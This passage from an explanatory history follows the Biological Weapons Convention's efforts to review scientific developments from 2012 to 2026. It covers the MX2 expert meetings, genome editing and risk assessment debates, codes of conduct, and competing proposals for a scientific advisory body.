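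Participants also said that scientific work got lost in the general business of the Convention. In the first science session of 2012, for example, delegates spent much of their time on the terms "biosafety" and "biosecurity". Cuba said that no international definition existed. The United States pointed to a common understanding from 2008, and Cuba answered that this was only one understanding and had no status. The argument mattered for national regulation, but it took time away from the review of enabling technologies. Participants suggested a separate meeting with its own report, an idea the States Parties adopted in 2017.

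In July 2012 the Chairman held an informal session on how the meeting was going. Delegates praised the side events as more forward-looking than the official sessions, but asked how the results of informal discussions could enter the official record. A government could repeat a point from a side event in its own statement, as the Netherlands did after the influenza event. Scientists without a delegation's support had fewer ways to get their points into the record.

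Participants also complained that States Parties did not get answers to specific questions. For example, answering Iran's question about influenza research required a technical account of the experiments and a shared view of what Article I permits, but the meeting produced two opposing national statements. A better scientific process could have given both sides an agreed description of the work, though it could not have settled the legal question.

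Some participants also saw too much input from non-specialists, while outside specialists often failed to explain what their advances meant for the treaty. Several thought there was too little interaction, but others replied that delegates who only listened still learned something.

### A small committee or an open group

By the time of the roundtable, Russia had proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee. The United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland had submitted their own papers, and Finland, Norway and Sweden had submitted a joint one. Participants sorted the ideas into two models. In the limited-membership model, States Parties would nominate a fixed number of technical experts to a committee or board. In the open-ended model, any interested State Party could take part.

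The limited-membership model resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can bring in extra specialists through temporary working groups. In 2012 one such group was studying how chemistry and biology were converging, and its members included an officer from the BWC's secretariat. The board also has a dedicated staff member who connects the scientists to the policy work, which a BWC committee would have lacked at the start.

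| | Limited-membership model | Open-ended model |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Continuity, and members who come to know the treaty and its politics | A wider range of expertise and broader participation |
| Main difficulty | Covering all the relevant sciences and regions with few seats | Keeping the group focused on specific tasks |
| Paying for experts from poorer countries | Probably a central budget shared by all States Parties | Probably voluntary funds from a few States Parties |
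| Support staff | Roughly the same need | Roughly the same need |

The roundtable did not settle on either model, but participants broadly agreed that experts should come from different regions and disciplines, that the group should be able to call on outsiders, and that it should advise the States Parties, not the secretariat. They also discussed appointing a single scientific adviser, but many thought a larger process would suit the Convention better. A dedicated staff member would cost about as much as four days of meetings with interpretation.

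How the group would report was harder to resolve. A chair could write a report quickly in a personal capacity, but it might carry less weight. A report that everyone had to approve would be more representative but would take up meeting time. One of the roundtable's working groups concluded that negotiating a consensus text in an open-ended meeting would take too much time from substantive discussion. Both working groups wanted the report to record disagreements among the experts.

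The experience of 2012 supports that concern. An open-ended group would have kept the breadth that participants valued, but if it also needed consensus, a single government could again have held up its conclusions. A small committee could work faster, but the political argument would then shift to choosing its members, which the States Parties would also have to agree on.

### The Eighth Review Conference

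When the conference met in November 2016, support for some kind of dedicated science review was broad, and one of the roundtable's working groups had already noticed an emerging consensus that the Convention needed one. Yet the conference agreed on no new work programme. According to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), the States Parties decided only to keep holding annual meetings and to work out their content later.

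Governments could agree that a science review was needed and still fail to adopt one, because it could not be adopted separately. Its form depended on the wider programme of annual meetings, as the roundtable's participants had recognised, and that programme required consensus. A government with no objection to a science committee could therefore still block it by objecting to another part of the programme.

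Governments had long disagreed about what the annual meetings were for. In December 2012, South Africa suggested ways to make them more effective. Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan were among those who replied that the mandate was clear and needed no discussion. Calls for a formal verification system also seemed more prominent at that meeting than a year earlier. The supporters of a science review had not agreed on a single model to propose. The States Parties did not settle on a new programme until December 2017.

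## A separate yearly meeting on science, 2018–2021

In December 2017 the Meeting of States Parties agreed on a work programme, which the Eighth Review Conference had failed to do a year earlier. The programme gave science its own yearly Meeting of Experts for the next three years.

### The December 2017 decision

The States Parties raised the yearly total from ten meeting days to twelve. The Meeting of States Parties kept four of them, and five separate Meetings of Experts, numbered MX1 to MX5, shared the other eight. These covered cooperation and assistance, science and technology, national implementation, the response to a biological attack, and ways of strengthening the Convention as an institution. MX2, the meeting on science, had two days. Its topics, which the BWC Meeting of Experts reproduced in its 2019 report, were:

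- scientific developments relevant to the Convention, with their risks and benefits and "a particular attention to positive implications"
- biological risk assessment and management
- a voluntary model code of conduct for biological scientists, and biosecurity education
- genome editing, in 2018 only
- any other developments that mattered to the Convention and to bodies such as the World Health Organization

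Participants in the 2016 roundtable had asked for a separate meeting with its own report, and MX2 was such a meeting. Experts also had four half-day sessions on science, up from two in 2012. The States Parties fixed only one theme in advance, so delegates could raise newer subjects in 2019 and 2020 without waiting for a Review Conference.

Other complaints still applied. MX2 had no members of its own, so nobody was responsible for answering delegations' technical questions between sessions. The meeting could produce only "a factual report reflecting its deliberations, including possible outcomes", and any conclusion needed consensus.

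Splitting the programme into five meetings also separated science, which went to MX2, from national law, which went to MX3, even though a change in laboratory methods may require a change in national law. Detailed discussion of such overlaps had no clear place in any one meeting, as the observer Richard Guthrie pointed out in *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018), one of his daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP).

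### Three sessions

| Session | Dates | Chair | Working papers | Other activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9–10 August 2018 | Pedro Luiz Dalcero, Brazil | 12 | Four side events |
| 2019 | 31 July and 2 August 2019 | Yury Nikolaichik, Belarus | 7 | Five technical briefings and eight side events |
| 2020 | 1–2 September 2021, after a pandemic delay | Kazuhiro Nakai, Japan | 12 | Two informal webinars before the session |

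The special topic in 2018 was genome editing, which means changing an organism's DNA at chosen points. The best-known tool, CRISPR, was not available when the Seventh Review Conference met in 2011, but many laboratories were using it five years later, according to CBW Events' *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021).

Delegates noted that editing a genome was only one step towards a weapon and that an attacker would need many other techniques. The Netherlands expected that, over the next five years, an attacker would be more likely to use a natural organism than an engineered one, and France agreed. This was close to the depositaries' view of recombinant DNA in 1980, but the Dutch forecast was easier to check because it covered a fixed period. Delegates also thought that very precise editing could complicate forensic work after an attack.

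Ten delegations spoke on genome editing, one for the Non-Aligned group. BWPP found the session more productive than those of recent years but thought too few delegations were willing to talk about science. Dalcero suggested that later sessions concentrate on risk assessment and the code of conduct, where delegations were closest to agreement. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a review of events in 2018, that Dalcero considered these two topics "the best prospect for an agreed outcome" on science at the next Review Conference.

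**Risk assessment** accordingly took up much of the 2019 session, which 96 States Parties attended. The United States presented tools for weighing risks and benefits, and the United Kingdom proposed examining whether existing frameworks would suit the Convention. The methods ranged from numerical models to structured discussions, in which experts work through a technology systematically. Numerical models are hard to apply to a technique that nobody has used as a weapon, because there are few data to put into them. Katie Bowman of the US National Academies described to delegates a workshop on discussion-based methods, held in Geneva the day before.

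Switzerland argued that assessments had to be continuous. According to BWPP's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019), Switzerland cited new information about CRISPR's long-term effects on genome stability, which could change the balance of risks and benefits for some uses. Delegates could learn of such a finding at a yearly meeting, but the format was poorly suited to following it up.

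Delegates also suggested deciding what level of risk was acceptable, and several wanted better methods for measuring benefits. They favoured broad principles that each country could adapt, but did not choose a method by the end of the session. The Chair noted in the summary that the Convention still had no agreed definition of biosafety or biosecurity, a problem that had already taken up time in 2012.

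Artificial intelligence came up briefly in 2019, in a discussion of how biology and digital technology were converging. According to BWPP's *MX2* (2019), one point raised was that machine learning could help defend computer systems against attacks that also used machine learning.

The three experts who spoke as guests that year all came from American institutions. One delegation asked for more geographical diversity, and the Chair encouraged all States Parties to nominate guests. The imbalance mattered because some governments already suspected that a science review would serve Western priorities.

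The most visible progress was on the code of conduct. China and Pakistan submitted a paper on a model code in 2018. In 2019, many delegations supported a voluntary code but disagreed about who should write it. Some governments preferred to leave the drafting to scientific societies, while others wanted States Parties to decide the content. There was also concern that a code might restrict scientific exchange.

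Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) then helped develop the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. The IAP, the network of academies behind the 2016 roundtable, endorsed the guidelines in July 2021, and China and Pakistan presented them to MX2 that September. Delegates stressed that the guidelines were voluntary and that countries could adapt them.

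MX2 gave delegates a place to develop the guidelines, but it could not adopt them. When the States Parties met in November 2021, no delegation opposed a proposal that the next Review Conference endorse the guidelines (BWPP, *The 2020 Meeting of States Parties*, 2021). Delegates were still arguing about them in August 2026, when the United States wanted to delete a reference to them from a draft report and Iran wanted to "take note" of them instead of "acknowledge" them (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

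### No consensus on the outcomes

The official report of the 2019 session lists who introduced papers and who spoke. On each topic, it records that "various views were expressed" without describing them. The substance of the discussion is in an annex that the Chair wrote. As in 2012, the meeting noted that the annex had not been agreed and had no status.

The mandate allowed the experts to report "possible outcomes", so that year Russia proposed adding a sentence to their report that recommended its plan for a Scientific Advisory Committee. Some delegations opposed the idea or the wording, and others feared it would set a precedent for long negotiations over recommendations at future sessions. Russia withdrew the amendment, and the Chair recorded it in his summary.

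The experts' reports next went to the December 2018 Meeting of States Parties, which focused mostly on the Convention's unpaid bills. The shortage of money had already cut the meeting from four formal days to three. The chairs of the five expert meetings had submitted papers with their reflections and proposals. After long negotiations, the final report contained one line on all five meetings: "No consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes".

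Guthrie, who observed the late-night talks, held the Iranian delegation responsible. In his account, which Lentzos quotes, China and Russia were visibly frustrated, although they had often been allied with Iran. The single line did not name any country, so this attribution depends on one experienced observer.

The chairs' papers had been contentious, and in 2019 the chairs wrote none. In the following year's chapter of the same title, Lentzos describes how Russia tried to replace them at the December meeting by circulating draft paragraphs on each of the five expert meetings. The American delegation replied that it could not agree to anything that came out of a discussion of the Russian text.

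Yann Hwang of France, who chaired the 2019 Meeting of States Parties, had meanwhile suggested a way to pass the experts' proposals to the Ninth Review Conference without a negotiated text. He and the chairs of the expert meetings would compile the proposals in an aide-memoire, update it after the 2020 sessions and make it available to the conference. The outgoing Chair would also write to the next one, with copies to all States Parties, and highlight the proposals most likely to win consensus.

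After the United States dismissed Russia's draft, Russia objected to a paragraph that mentioned the aide-memoire. It had not objected while its draft was under discussion. The meeting deleted every reference to the aide-memoire and repeated the 2018 sentence on the lack of consensus, although this time it thanked the chairs for their work.

None of these accounts suggests that a scientific finding caused the deadlock. As in 2016, a dispute about another part of the package could hold up the results on science. After the 2018 meeting, Lentzos argued that the search for consensus watered down texts and took time that delegates could have spent on scientific advances.

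MX2 looks more successful as a discussion than as a source of agreed results. BWPP said the expert meetings were meant for exchanging ideas, not reaching consensus, and reported that the sessions were detailed and increasingly interactive. National officials could take home what they learned. But the programme was also meant to lead to effective action, which required some agreement among the States Parties.

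### Germany's proposal for an expert forum

At the 2019 session, Germany submitted a paper proposing a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum. The Netherlands and Sweden co-sponsored the paper, and a correction later added Chile. The forum would have 21 members from all three regional groups and would give the States Parties scientific advice. It was close in size to the 20-member committee Russia had proposed in 2016.

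The forum was a version of the limited-membership model from 2016. Its members could have continued the work between sessions, which nobody at MX2 was required to do. Revill and colleagues suggest that a group of 20 to 25 people could fill gaps in its expertise with guest speakers, workshops or temporary working groups.

Delegates at the 2019 session broadly supported a more systematic review. Like the participants in the 2016 roundtable, many wanted experts from different regions and disciplines. They also asked for adequate money and protection from political influence, and some insisted on open-ended participation. Others questioned whether the Convention needed another mechanism, and Iran was sceptical of anything new. Some delegates also warned against copying the advisory board of the chemical weapons organisation, because the two treaties work differently.

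The debate had shifted by September 2021. Nakai had drawn up a table comparing the proposals and held informal consultations on them before the session. A UNIDIR presentation accompanying Germany's new paper considered a hybrid as well as the two existing models. Switzerland observed that the debate was moving from a choice between two models to a search for balance between inclusiveness and manageability. At the Meeting of States Parties two months later, BWPP noted a lack of comments in favour of either original model and several references to a hybrid.

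### What governments told UNIDIR

In their 2021 survey, Revill and colleagues also asked how much governments supported a new mechanism. Anonymous responses came from 42 of the convention's 183 members: 18 in the Non-Aligned group, 17 in the Western Group and 7 in the Eastern European Group.

Of these, 39 called a mechanism for reviewing science "important" or "essential". Respondents from the Western Group were the most likely to choose "essential". On membership, 23 respondents preferred a limited number of participants, most often between 10 and 30, and 12 preferred some form of open-ended participation. The other seven preferred neither.

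Respondents also wanted more than MX2 was producing. Asked what a mechanism should provide, and allowed more than one answer, 36 chose analysis, 32 chose recommendations and 31 chose information. Revill and colleagues were unsure how States Parties would use recommendations, since national policy depends on many things besides science.

The survey is useful evidence that support came from more than one regional group, but it cannot show that a proposal would have succeeded. Participation was voluntary, and the Western Group supplied almost as many responses as the much larger Non-Aligned group. The survey cautions that its results are not statistically representative.

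Some governments initially sent conflicting answers from different departments, and UNIDIR asked them to settle on one. This suggests that even a recorded preference was not always a firm national position. The German government was a partner in the project and was also promoting its own mechanism, although the study set out several models and their drawbacks. Of the 42 respondents, 39 supported the proposal, but the other three could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

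### The objections

The governments that considered a mechanism unimportant or only somewhat important gave two reasons. One was that it was not justified in the "absence of a verification mechanism". The other was that the States Parties should first have an "institutional mechanism for the implementation of" Article X, the provision on peaceful cooperation.

Both objections concern the order in which the States Parties should strengthen the treaty. Without verification, a science body could describe a possible misuse, but no inspectors could check for it. Its findings could also add to the old dispute over export controls, and a country that thought an export refusal unfair would have no comparable body to turn to. Bargaining was also a motive, because a government that accepted the science body first would have less to offer in return for the measure it wanted.

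States took similar positions at the expert meetings of 2021. At MX2, Cuba said that advances in biology showed the need for a legally binding instrument covering the whole Convention. Iran said that the science review had already become more extensive since the creation of MX2, and mentioned the possibility of adopting a cooperation committee in parallel with a new review process.

Supporters of a mechanism answered the point about cooperation by arguing that delegates need to understand new vaccines or diagnostic tests before they can decide which are worth sharing, so delaying the science review could also hold back work under Article X. This is a good reason to want a science body, but it does not guarantee that anyone will share the technology with developing countries.

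In November 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, proposed an expert working group on further measures, including some that would "enhance assurance of compliance". BWPP called the proposal a change in the American position.

### The Ninth Review Conference

In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the Convention. Its seven subjects include science and technology, cooperation under Article X, and compliance and verification. The conference also proposed two mechanisms, one to review science and one to support cooperation, and left it to the Working Group to "make appropriate recommendations" for establishing them. This placed the objectors' two demands alongside the science review. The decision did not require any government to give up its position on verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the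 Working Group* (2025) records that it left the mandate of the earlier negotiating group unchanged.

In early December 2026 the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science, The Brussels Times reported. Delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the Working Group's draft report by late August, according to CBW Events, but the group had only one session left, on 7–11 December, to adopt it by consensus and send it to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.
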